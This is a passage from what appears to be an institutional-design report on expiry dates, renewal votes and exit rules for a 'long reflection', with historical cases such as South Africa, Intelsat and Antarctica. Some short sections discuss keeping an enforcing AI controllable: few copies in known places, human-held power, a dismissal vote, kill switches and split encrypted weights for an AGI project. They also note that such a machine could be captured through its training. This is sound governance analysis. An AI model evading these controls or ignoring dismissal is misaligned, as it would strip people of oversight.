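| Circle of guardians | It pays or threatens all of them together | An honest guard reports the others, and somebody outside the circle replaces them |
| Armed public | It harms the same minority each time, so the rest stand aside | People change their minds, sometimes after bloodshed |
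| Machine | It shapes the training, or wins the votes that the machine obeys | They use the amendment procedure, if the machine follows it |

A court is the easiest of the four to capture, and a public of billions is probably the hardest, unless one side has automated soldiers. The public is also the worst at making small corrections, because people won't rebel over the wording of one rule. A machine is very hard to capture after its training but perhaps quite easy to capture during it, when a small team decides what it will value. Its training is therefore the most important stage to guard, but it happens before the assembly has any record of who can be trusted.

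The ban on settlement is the strongest case for using machines, because a launch can't be undone and people may react too slowly. The founders could give a machine the narrow power to hold a craft on the ground. To release it, two of the three sets of human guardians would have to agree that the craft was harmless or that the delegates had lifted the ban. If the machine holds a harmless craft, the craft's owners lose some time. Two captured sets of guardians could still let a craft go, so this is weaker than a perfect machine, but it lets people correct the machine's errors without amending the rules.

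Dismissing the machine should also be easier than lifting the ban. Sixty-seven votes in a single ballot could return its work to human inspectors while the ban stayed in force. Shipowners who won that vote would face weaker enforcement, but they would still need the second ballot ten years later to launch lawfully.

This dismissal power is useless if the machine can ignore it. The founders should therefore keep only a few copies of the AI, in publicly known places, and leave the power supply in human hands, even though hiding copies around the world would help the institution last for millions of years. Having only a few copies in known places would make it easier for a disaster or an enemy to destroy the machine, so the human inspectors would have to be ready to take over at once.

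## Setting expiry and renewal dates

A faction with 30 of the assembly's 100 seats can keep a bad rule almost indefinitely, because 67 of the other 70 delegates must vote together to repair it. If the rule instead expires on a set date unless the assembly votes to keep it, the faction has to find the votes. This provision is called a sunset clause, and the vote to keep the rule is called reauthorization.

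### Twenty years by which clock

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution should end after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorize it, because advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. He thinks the case is strongest where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with AI rights, the use of resources in space, and perhaps the governance of a project to build artificial general intelligence. A short term can also make other countries more willing to sign an agreement, as it did with the satellite organisation Intelsat.

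Twenty calendar years is the natural term for a law, but MacAskill also suggests using "subjective" time, under which a law would expire once the world had done a certain amount of computation. Calendar time works today because knowledge usually grows at a fairly steady rate. If AI packs a century of progress into a decade, a 20-year law would stay in force through 200 years' worth of change.

Expiry dates based on computation would keep pace as computing speeds up, but renewals can become too frequent. Suppose the world's computers do one unit of work in the first year and double their output every year, and the founders set a rule to expire after 20 units. The yearly running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, so the rule expires in its fifth year. Two more terms of 20 units end in the sixth year and another three in the seventh, when human delegates would be voting on the same rule about every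 four months. The founders could instead make each new term equal to 20 years of computing at the rate when that term begins, and the votes would then come a little over four years apart.

Whoever owns the data centres can manipulate an expiry date that depends on the amount of computation performed. A company could run pointless calculations to bring the date forward to a year when its allies hold more seats, or hide its machines to delay it. The founders could limit this manipulation by letting a rule expire after 20 calendar years or after a set amount of computation, whichever comes first, but never within five years of the last vote.

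MacAskill also mentions limits on taking resources in space that would begin only after some event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. An event could end a rule in the same way. Somebody has to announce that the event has happened, though, and measuring an economy is much easier than deciding whether an "intelligence explosion" has begun.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

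In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson calculates how long laws and debts should last. He starts from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it but not use it up. He argues that the dead have no rights over it, so no generation can bind the next with its debts or its laws.

To find out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagines that everybody is born on the same day. The mortality tables gave a person of 21 another 34 years, so this generation could sign a contract for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at 54. Because real generations overlap, he then counts from the day of the contract until most of the adults alive on that day have died. Using the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, he imagines a society in which that many people are born each year and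 die at those ages. It always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21, and half of those adults are dead after 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this to 19 years and concludes that every constitution and every law expires after that time. He also wanted copyrights to last 19 years instead of 14, partly to get people used to the number.

Jefferson argues that the power of the living to repeal laws they dislike is not equivalent to having laws expire, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them. He thinks that in practice people can manage a law that ends by itself far more easily than one they have to repeal.

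### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea was a great one but would work badly. He argued that a constitution rewritten so often would lose the respect that age brings, and that each revision might create new factions. A government that had to be actively renewed would also risk an interregnum, a period with no government, if the renewal did not come in time.

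Madison thought expiry dates would also work badly for ordinary laws. Most property rights depend on those laws, so property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and people who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. Shrewd people would profit from the uncertainty at everyone else's expense. He also disagreed that debts should expire with the generation that took them on. A loan to repel an invasion helps people who are not yet born, so it seems fair that they should repay some of it.

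His alternative was tacit assent, the inference that people accept a law if they could repeal it and don't. He doubted that society could do without this inference, because even majority rule rests on an agreement that people born later never expressly accepted. Without tacit assent, the majority could not bind newcomers until each of them had expressly accepted the rules.

Tacit assent is a good argument for rules that 51 delegates can repeal, since silence from a majority that could act at any time suggests consent, but it is a poor argument for rules in the highest tier, where 66 delegates can vote against a rule and still have to live under it. Expiry dates are therefore most useful in the highest tier, but Madison's interregnum is also most dangerous there, because the sudden disappearance of those rules would do the most harm.

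In *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2017), the political theorist Jörg Tremmel distinguishes a sunset constitution, which lapses on a set date, a perpetual one, which nobody may change, and one that stays in force until enough people object. Almost every real constitution is of the third kind. Tremmel would keep that default but add a reform commission at fixed intervals, so that somebody has to look for mistakes even when no party wants to.

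### If people stop dying

Jefferson's number depends on death rates. If everybody lived to exactly 80 and there were equally many adults of every age, half of the adults would die within about 30 years. If everybody lived to 1,000, it would take about 490 years. In a society of digital people, or of people whose medicine has stopped ageing, the majority that made a law might never die, so by Jefferson's reasoning the law might never expire.

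One could repair the argument by counting newcomers instead of deaths, so that a law expires when adults who never had a vote on it outnumber those who did. With no deaths and a population growing at 1% a year, this would take 70 years. But digital people could copy themselves within hours, and the faction that copied fastest could force a vote on any rule whenever it liked.

Jefferson's practical point about repeal holds up much better, and may even become stronger. Death and retirement now break up factions that nobody can outvote, but thirty captured delegates who never die could keep their seats indefinitely.

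The case for a long reflection also supports expiry dates even if the founders are still alive, because they expect everyone, themselves included, to know more later. A woman of 400 has no complaint under Jefferson's principle about a rule she voted for at 30, but she may well have learned that it was a mistake. On this view, the right term depends on how fast people learn, and a computation clock is a rather crude measure of that.

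### Renewal with 30 captured delegates

Now suppose the assembly reverses its default, so that a rule expires unless enough delegates renew it. Thirty captured delegates vote to renew a bad rule that helps their faction, and against renewing a good safeguard that hinders it. Each of the other 70 votes to renew the safeguard with probability 0.75 and the bad rule with probability 0.4, the same probabilities as for good and harmful amendments.

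| Procedure | Bad rule the faction likes stays in force | Good safeguard the faction dislikes stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless 67 delegates renew it | 2% | almost never |
| Lapses unless 51 delegates renew it | 97% | 71% |
| Stays unless 67 delegates repeal it | almost always | almost always |

When renewal takes 67 votes, the expiry date works as Jefferson hoped, and the bad rule lapses 98% of the time. But the safeguard lapses too, because renewing it takes 67 of the 70 free delegates. Familiarity might make the safeguard more popular than the model assumes, but even if each free delegate backed it with probability 0.9, it would survive only about 7% of the time. When renewal takes 51 votes, both the safeguard and the bad rule usually survive.

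In the rows with a 67-vote requirement, good and bad rules have nearly the same chance of surviving, and that chance depends on the default. So the founders can ask which default would do less damage if the assembly could not override it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ban on settlement is a mistake, that keeping a mistaken ban does 1 unit of harm, and that losing a sound one does 100. If the ban stays by default, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If it lapses by default, the expected harm is 0.9 × 100, or 90. Now suppose there is an even chance that a power to detain suspected smugglers without a hearing is a mistake, that abuse of it would do 10 units of harm, and that losing a useful power would do 1. If the power stays by default, the expected harm is 0.5 × 10, or 5. If it lapses by default, the expected harm is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. These numbers are invented, but large changes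 in them would not alter which default does less harm in each case.

This suggests that powers should lapse by default and restraints should persist. If a useful power lapses, delegates can vote for it again next year, but if a restraint on space settlement lapses, they can't recall the ships that have launched since.

The need for repeated renewals strengthens the case for keeping restraints in force without a vote. Over a thousand years, a ban with a 20-year term would come up for renewal 50 times. Even if no faction had captured any voters, a good rule would win 67 votes only about 97% of the time, so its chance of passing all 50 renewals would be about one in four.

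### Where the principle breaks down

It can be hard to separate powers from restraints. A censorship law restrains speakers, but it also gives the censors power. The inspectors' right to enter shipyards is a power, but the ban on settlement would have little effect without it. If renewing that right took 67 votes every ten years, any 34 delegates could end enforcement by staying away.

The test for entrenchment gives better answers, since it depends on whether people could still notice and undo the mistake of letting a rule lapse. If a censorship law lapsed by mistake, the delegates could pass it again, so it should be allowed to expire. If all inspections stopped, a secret fleet might leave before anybody voted to restore them, so the duty to inspect should persist. The list of places where inspectors may search can expire, provided that a shorter list replaces it.

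AI rights are harder, and the principle conflicts with MacAskill's suggestion to make decisions about them temporary. A right not to be deleted is a restraint on everybody else, and if it lapsed for a year, the deletions in that year would be final. A right to vote is a power, which suggests giving it an expiry date, but if the AIs were numerous enough by then, they would control the renewal vote. A sunset clause does little when a rule gives its beneficiaries enough power to renew it themselves, as with a temporary world government that commands all the armies on its expiry date.

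American law offers a rough test of each half of the principle. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two survived a series of short extensions until March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another. Default expiry worked poorly here because the majority that could renew a power could also remove its expiry date. The founders should therefore let delegates renew a power for another term but require the highest tier to make it permanent.

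The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. This requirement was initially set to expire after five years, but Congress renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 390 to 33 in the House. A safeguard with broad support can therefore survive repeated votes. But each renewal was a chance to lose it, and legislators who fear losing a compromise tend not to reopen its details. In 2006 Congress kept choosing the states with a formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s, and the Supreme Court struck the formula down for that reason in 2013.

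### What takes the place of a lapsed rule

When a rule lapses, there may be no rule in its place, the previous rule may return, or a caretaker rule that the founders wrote for this purpose may take effect. The choice among these can matter more than the number of votes needed to renew the rule.

In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained that whoever drafts a proposal can win approval for a text closer to what they want if the voters dislike the alternative. Suppose the assembly's rule on launches is about to expire. The possible replacements lie on a scale from 0 (no launches) to 100 (no limits), and the delegates' favourite points are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The shipowners, who want 100, write the new text, and the others can only accept it or let the old rule lapse. Each delegate accepts the text if it is at least as close to their favourite as whatever would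 follow a lapse.

| What follows a lapse | Loosest rule the shipowners can get with 51 votes | Loosest rule they can get with 67 votes |
|---|---|---|
| No rule at all (100) | 100 | 100 |
| A strict earlier rule (10) | 90 | 58 |
| A caretaker rule (40) | 60 | 40 |

If nothing replaces an expired rule, the shipowners get exactly what they want without having to propose anything. MacAskill would make limits on space resources temporary, which carries this danger. A temporary limit is safe if nobody may take anything new when it ends, but very unsafe if everybody may then take whatever they can reach.

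With 51 votes, the strict earlier rule lets the shipowners get almost everything, because delegates in the middle would rather have a lax rule at 90 than go back to 10. A strict fallback therefore isn't necessarily safe. American tax law provides a real example. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in full at the end of 2012, which would have brought back the earlier tax rules. Nearly everybody in Congress wanted to avoid higher taxes on ordinary families, and the Democrats used this to raise the top rate in return for making most of the cuts permanent.

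A caretaker rule near the middle weakens whoever writes the text, but it also removes the pressure to agree. At the table's 67-vote threshold, the shipowners can't change the caretaker rule at all, and opponents who wanted it stricter would also need 67 votes. Spain's constitution extends the old budget when parliament fails to pass a new one, and the country ran on its 2023 budget through 2024 and 2025. The United States has no such rule, so when Congress failed to agree on spending in October 2025, much of the federal government closed for 43 days. Spain avoided Madison's interregnum, but its parliament lost most of its reason to pass a new budget.

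For the assembly, a caretaker rule seems best for anything that could cause irreversible harm. It should let existing licences continue, bar new ones, and require a fresh vote every year until the delegates agree.

### Rules that came up for renewal

India's constitution of 1950 reserved seats in parliament and the state assemblies for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that had long been excluded, but only for ten years. Parliament has extended the reservation seven times, most recently until 2030. The groups may still need the seats, or parties may be afraid to offend so many voters. There is slight evidence for the second explanation. In 2020 parliament kept these seats but let lapse a separate provision for up to two appointed members from the small Anglo-Indian community. Two examples can't settle the question, and the Anglo-Indians may also have needed their seats less.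 Still, a renewal vote seems to measure the strength of a rule's supporters at least as well as it measures the rule's merit.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's expiry date gave countries without nuclear weapons leverage, but they could use it only once. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, because several of these countries would not promise to forgo the weapons for ever. At the end of that term, a majority of the parties had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In return, countries without the weapons got a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, and three of the five review conferences between 2000 and 2022 ended without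 an agreed final document. The bargain may still have been a good one, since the collapse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been worse than slow disarmament.

Fourteen American states use a milder form of renewal. They regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, which stays in force if voters refuse. According to *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions* (Dinan 2022), five of these states ask every ten years, eight every twenty, and Michigan every sixteen. Votes of this kind produced 25 of roughly 250 state conventions. Most of those 25 were in New Hampshire, where a convention was the only way to amend the constitution until 1964, because the legislature could not propose amendments itself. The last full-scale convention in any state, held in Rhode Island in 1986, also came from such a vote.

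On 3 November 2026, Michigan voted again on whether to call a constitutional convention. Dailey (2026), in *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, reported that 75.5% had voted no when the Associated Press called the result, with 15% of votes counted. Lupher, in *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026?*, reports earlier no votes of 76.7% in 1978, 72.1% in 1994 and 66.6% in 2010. The next vote is due in 2042.

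The voters can't all be content with the text, since they have approved 45 of the 98 amendments put to them since 1963. The campaign against a convention suggests that opposition comes from fear instead. *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) reported that the campaign spent nearly $3 million. Its members included Planned Parenthood and Right to Life, which oppose each other on abortion. Opponents warned that special interests could rewrite the document and undo provisions such as the 2022 abortion amendment. Dinan finds that people elsewhere also worry that a convention would open a "Pandora's box".

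A single vote on a whole constitution makes each voter risk the parts they value most. The assembly would do better to review one rule at a time while the others are protected. But rules often come from a bargain, and a faction that has already received its half could then let the other half lapse. So rules from the same bargain should expire together.

The automatic question does have one clear merit: legislators can't prevent it. They tend to oppose conventions, according to Dinan, because delegates might weaken the legislature or compete for its seats. For nearly a century, Vermont had a "council of censors" that met every seven years and could call a convention, which it did ten times. This is close to what Tremmel wants. It is also more promising for the assembly than Michigan's question, because a council can study the rules and propose specific changes before anybody votes.

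### Studies of temporary laws and constitutions

Legal scholars disagree about temporary laws. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they suit newly recognised dangers, because they force legislators to decide again once they know more. Rebecca Kysar, who studied American tax law, thought that expiry dates mostly gave legislators repeated chances to collect campaign contributions from whoever wanted an extension. The tax credit for research supports her view. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. If a power in the assembly expired every five years, delegates could likewise seek favours at each renewal from whoever wanted to keep it.

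The legal scholar Ozan Varol (2016) makes the case for temporary constitutions. He argues that people who write constitutions in a time of upheaval know little about how their choices will turn out. A temporary text lets them learn from experience, and it makes agreement easier because the losing side has to concede less. These are good reasons for the founders to give their first rulebook a short life, much as MacAskill suggests. But Varol has also described "constitutional stickiness". According to the journal software company Scholastica, he finds that countries tend to keep their old arrangements even in times of great change, because change is burdensome and drafters favour what they know. If he is right, the delegates may re-adopt most of a temporary rulebook, including its mistakes, without much thought.

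Real constitutions rarely carry expiry dates, but many don't last long anyway. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. More than half do not last 20 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than nineteen years, which is by coincidence the term Jefferson proposed.

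Jefferson wanted a calm reconsideration on a known date, but about half of the constitutional replacements took effect within three years of a change of regime, so they are not evidence that his plan would work. In Elkins and colleagues' account, constitutions usually end because an ambitious leader finds the limits inconvenient, often in a war or another crisis. Frequent replacement needn't involve any rethinking. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844, by their count, and an authoritarian government for most of that time.

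They also compared constitutions on 92 features to see how much of the text persists. The correlation was 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. A replacement therefore changes a good deal, though it keeps more than a fresh start would. Founders who want delegates to correct one clause should not make them rewrite the whole text.

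Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. Norway's, for example, dates from 1814. In a paper reported by The Local, a news site, Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to how easily Norwegians can change it, and say that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100. The causation may partly run the other way, since stable countries can more safely have flexible rules. But the finding suggests that an expiry date is a substitute for easy amendment, and that rules which 51 delegates can change at any time hardly need one.

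### Dates for the assembly's rules

| Rule | What happens on the date | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on settlement, delegates' seats and votes, duty to inspect | A council reviews them every 20 years, but they don't expire | The rule stays, and lifting it still takes two ballots of 67 votes |
| What the inspectors may search | Expires every 10 years, and renewal takes 60 votes | A shorter list applies |
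| Rights to use resources in the solar system | Expire after 20 years, and renewal takes 67 votes | Holders may not expand, and nobody else may claim anything |
| Enforcement by machine | Expires every 10 years, and renewal takes 60 votes | Human inspectors take over |
| Extra launch limits that 51 delegates added | Expire after 10 years, and renewal takes 51 votes | The basic ban remains |

The council for the first row could be chosen by lot, with the power to put one amendment of its own to the assembly. The amendment would still need the usual votes, so a faction with 34 seats could block it. But a captured assembly would at least have to do so in public, after hearing what was wrong.

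The rules' expiry dates should fall in different years. If everything expired at once, a faction that cared about one rule could threaten all the others, and a panic that year could ruin them all. The delegates should also be able to vote on a renewal more than once in the last few years of a term. With no captured delegates, a good rule fails to get 67 votes about 3% of the time. Allowing a second vote cuts that to less than once in a thousand renewals, as long as the second vote doesn't simply repeat the first. It also roughly doubles the chance that a captured assembly renews a bad rule at 67 votes, but only from 2% to about 4%.

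## Ending the interim period

The founders put the exit rule in the highest tier, next to the amendment rule, because ending the reflection removes every other rule at once. If 51 delegates could declare it finished, the 55 shipowners could end the ban on settlement without the 67 votes needed to lift it, because the ban would end with the assembly that enforces it. They could then send out their ships and decide the question while everybody else was still debating it. If the declaration took all 100 votes, a single delegate could block it forever and so preserve the assembly, its inspectors, its budget and the delegates' own seats.

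Hanson takes the second danger seriously, since people might grow fond of a static world and a small group could veto any proposal to leave it. In the same post on Overcoming Bias he quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could keep up a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. This could happen even if the delegates aren't greedy. A long reflection is worth starting partly because another century's delay is tiny compared with billions of years, and that argument is just as strong at the end of each century.

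### Four exit tests and how to cheat them

The simplest exit rule is a fixed date. A clerk can check whether it has passed, and nobody has to agree that the thinking is complete. But a faction that expects to be the strongest on that date can just wait. The shipowners, for example, could reject every compromise and spend the years preparing. A date is also a guess about how long the thinking will take, and published guesses range from a few years to a million. If the delegates can move the date to correct the guess, whoever has the votes to move it decides when the reflection ends.

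With a supermajority test, the reflection ends when, for example, 67 of 100 delegates vote to end it. Any 34 delegates can then prolong it, while a faction that wants to end it has to reach 67 votes in only one year. In the assembly where a panic occurs one year in ten, a harmful proposal gets 67 votes almost 10% of the time.

The founders could instead require lasting agreement, such as 67 votes in each of five ballots held ten years apart. If panics in different years are unrelated, a harmful proposal has less than a one in 100,000 chance of passing all five, while a good proposal has about an 87% chance. But this test gives opponents five chances to block a proposal, so a group that wanted to stay in office would only have to buy enough votes once every forty years. A group that wanted to end the interim period could use those forty years to raise a generation that had never heard the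 opposing arguments. Lasting agreement is good evidence only if people were free to disagree the whole time, which is another reason to protect free debate.

A staged release lets people take reversible steps before irreversible ones, but its weakness is that somebody has to decide which steps are reversible. Building ships looks reversible because the delegates could scrap them, but once a fleet is ready to leave, they may prefer to let it go. No departure is a cautious first stage, because the nearest star is more than four light years away. An order to come back would take more than four years to reach settlers there, and they could ignore it.

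### South Africa's two constitutions

South Africa combined a deadline, a supermajority and an outside check when it replaced white minority rule. The African National Congress (ANC) expected to win any free election and wanted an elected body to write the constitution. In March 1992, the ANC proposed giving this body four months and dissolving it for new elections if it failed, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform*, an account of the talks. The governing National Party wanted guarantees before it gave up power. The parties settled on an interim constitution, which the white-dominated parliament approved by 247 votes to 45 in December 1993, according to Peace Accords Matrix.

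South Africa's interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993*, took effect with the election of April 1994. Under chapter 5, the two houses of the new parliament sat together as a Constitutional Assembly and had two years to pass a final constitution by a two-thirds majority of all members. The final text also had to comply with 34 principles that the negotiators had agreed on before the election, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it did.

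The drafters planned in some detail for a failure to agree on a final text. If a text won a majority but fell short of two thirds, seven independent experts would have 30 days to suggest changes, which counted only if all seven agreed. If that failed too, a simple majority of the assembly could approve a draft. Once the court had certified the draft, it would go to a referendum, where it would need 60% of the votes cast. If the voters rejected it, the president would dissolve parliament, and the next assembly would have one year to adopt a text and would need the votes of only 60% of its members to do so.

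These fallbacks gave both sides a reason to compromise. The ANC held 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of two thirds, so it could not pass a constitution alone. But it had won almost 63% of the votes in 1994, so it had a fair chance of winning a referendum, and if it kept its seats at a new election, it would have more than the 294 votes then needed. The smaller parties therefore knew that refusing to agree would probably bring them a worse text. The ANC could expect to win in the end, but only after months of delay and a risky national vote.

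The deadline was hard to evade because changing it required a two-thirds vote of the assembly, and a majority that large could pass the constitution instead. If a simple majority could have extended the deadline, the ANC could have governed under the interim terms for as long as it liked.

The timetable still left no time for the experts' 30 days if a text failed on the deadline, about 8 May 1996. The assembly amended the exit rule on 29 March, less than six weeks before the deadline. According to notes from the archive of We the People SA, the first purpose was to make sure that the experts could still receive a draft that failed on 8 May. The South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* (1996) also gave the assembly three months to pass an amended version if the court refused to certify a text, which the earlier rules had not covered.

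The assembly passed the constitution on 8 May by 421 votes to 2, while the Inkatha Freedom Party stayed away. *The Constitutional Court's first ruling*, the court's own account, reports that the court heard at least 47 advocates for 29 parties, organisations and individuals in July. On 6 September the court unanimously refused to certify the text. Among other defects, the amendment procedure was too easy, the bill of rights was not properly entrenched, and the provinces had lost too much power. The assembly passed a corrected version on 11 October. The judges certified it on 4 December, finding that the assembly had "conscientiously" repaired the eight defective provisions, according to *The Constitutional Court's second ruling*.

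The interim terms protected the outgoing rulers in two ways. The first was a temporary share of power. Any party with 80 of the 400 seats in the lower house could name a deputy president, and any party with 20 could claim places in the cabinet. The National Party won 82 seats, so its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. The final constitution did not require a coalition after 1999, and the party left the government within weeks of the vote on that constitution in May 1996. The second protection was the principles, which had a longer-lasting effect because they shaped the final constitution.

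An article on The Heritage Portal, a South African history site, points out how odd it was that unelected judges used principles written by unelected negotiators to overrule the country's first fully democratic assembly. The complaint is fair, but the arrangement was temporary. Although the interim constitution barred any change to the principles, they bound the assembly only until the new constitution took effect. After that, South Africans could amend their constitution under its own rules. This is the safest use of an unamendable clause among this report's examples because it applied only for a short time.

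The founders of the reflection can't copy the principles, since many concerned substance, such as the powers of the provinces. A reflection that had to reach conclusions the founders had already approved would have little purpose. A court could safely check whether the delegates had kept debate free and counted the votes correctly, and leave the conclusion to them. The founders also shouldn't rely too heavily on one success. If the ANC had won 15 more seats, it could have passed its own text at once, limited only by the principles and the court.

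### Intelsat's unenforced deadline

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, also began under interim terms. The United States led it and was in a much stronger position than the ANC. It had the technology, and in 1964 it had about 60% of the votes on the governing committee, with a guarantee of keeping more than half however many countries joined. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that the American government had created, managed the system.

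Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the other countries accepted this. Everybody expected the American lead to shrink, which would put the Europeans in a stronger bargaining position later. They gave the United States control for the early years in return for a promise to renegotiate. American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

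The United States also got the decision that mattered most to it when Intelsat adopted satellites in geostationary orbit, where each one stays above the same point on the Equator. These satellites could serve poor countries with simpler ground stations, which suited the United States in its contest with the Soviet Union. Later negotiators could change the voting and the management, but the satellite network was already in place.

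Even so, the allies had some influence from the start. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), fourteen kinds of decision needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. South Africa similarly lowered its threshold from two thirds to 60% after a failed attempt.

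The weak part of the treaty was its provision for ending the interim period. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and members were to aim to have them in effect by 1 January 1970. But under article XV the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it, so a country that liked the interim terms lost nothing if the target was missed. The committee reported on time, but the conference that followed met in several rounds and did not agree on a text until May 1971. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late.

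The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) suggests that a deadline with a penalty can speed up approval. The permanent agreement needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the shares, and it could not take effect more than 18 months after it opened for signature on 20 August 1971. If members missed that date, they would lose the agreement. Iran, the Philippines, South Korea, Argentina and Jamaica completed their approvals between 12 and 14 December 1972, and the agreement came into force eight days before the limit. Other things may have hurried the members, but they met this deadline after missing the 1970 target.

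The United States held more than a third of the shares, and no permanent agreement could take effect without it, but it accepted worse terms. No member could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and COMSAT would lose its management role after six more years. A member with 40% of the votes could still defeat a proposal under the ordinary two-thirds rule, but a proposal could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it. Similarly, 85% of the member states could approve an amendment whatever shares they held. These alternatives meant that one large member could not block the rest indefinitely.

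The Americans may have kept their promise because they gave up little by doing so. By 1971 their network was running, and they still needed other countries to build ground stations and buy its services. Their bargain doesn't show that a leader would hand over control if its lead were growing.

### Antarctica's claims without a settlement

The Antarctic treaties, by contrast, require no final settlement. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. Under article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, none of them gives up its claim, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Britain gains no legal advantage by building another base, so it has less reason to rush to build one. The treaty came into force in 1961 and has no expiry date. Since 1991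 any country with full voting rights has been able to call a conference to review it, but none has.

The ban on mining, which the same countries added in the Madrid Protocol of 1991, does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. The protocol came into force on 14 January 1998, and for fifty years its parties can change the ban only if every country with full voting rights agrees. After that, any one of those countries may call a review conference. To lift the ban, the conference would need a majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 26 countries that had full voting rights in 1991. Three quarters of the countries with full voting rights at the time of the review would then have to ratify the change, including all 26 of the original countries, so any one of those 26 could keep the ban in place. A binding set of rules for mining would also have to be in force.

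The one way out is that any party may withdraw from the protocol, with two years' notice, if a change to the ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption. This gives a majority that wants the change some leverage over a country that refuses to ratify it. The same rule would be useless for the ban on settlement, because that ban exists to prevent withdrawal.

The freeze on claims is worth copying. If the delegates declared that nothing anyone did during the reflection could create a right to another star, whoever had a fleet ready first would gain less from it, at least while somebody could still enforce the declaration. Antarctica is a rather easy case, though, because mining there would be expensive and few people want to live there, so the freeze has held against only weak pressure. Antarctica also fits Hanson's fear uncomfortably well, since nobody has resolved the claims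 in more than sixty years and hardly anybody is trying to.

### A temporary government for an AI project

MacAskill and Hadshar want any international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to start under interim terms too, because it might turn into a world government. They suggest a binding agreement to renegotiate the terms after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. They argue that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it much better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

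MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. Like Intelsat's first treaty, the draft has the weakness of not specifying what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and changing the treaty would take two thirds, so the other members could not outvote it. If the negotiations failed, the United States would probably keep its majority, and half the project's computing power would be on its territory.

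Another problem with the vote shares is that they could let the United States take major decisions alone. Companies may buy up to 23% of the project's equity, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23%, and the two-thirds test counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. MacAskill's summary of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and this one is easy to fix.

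Timing is a harder problem. Intelsat's leader expected to grow weaker, whereas a country that leads in AGI might expect to grow stronger. Forethought's Intelsat paper acknowledges that such a country might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. At ten times today's pace, the five years after AGI would bring fifty years' worth of change, and by then the leader might be able to ignore the other members. MacAskill and Hadshar describe a point at which the first project decides what happens next for the world and may or may not choose to give power back. A promise to renegotiate after that point depends on the leader's goodwill unless the other members already hold something the leader needs.

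MacAskill's note includes two safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. The leaders of all founding members would have kill switches for the project's data centres, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the members agreed. These safeguards would work only if the members installed them before AGI arrived and nobody could secretly train a replacement model elsewhere.

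The treaty could also penalize members that benefit from delay. After the deadline, for example, no country could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the project could not deploy new models until members had approved a permanent agreement. The United States would then want to finish on time. But it might refuse to sign, since the deadline it accepted in 1964 carried no penalty. An agreement may be possible only with a weak promise to finish on time, in which case the other members should know that the promise is weak when they sign.

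### An exit rule for 100 delegates

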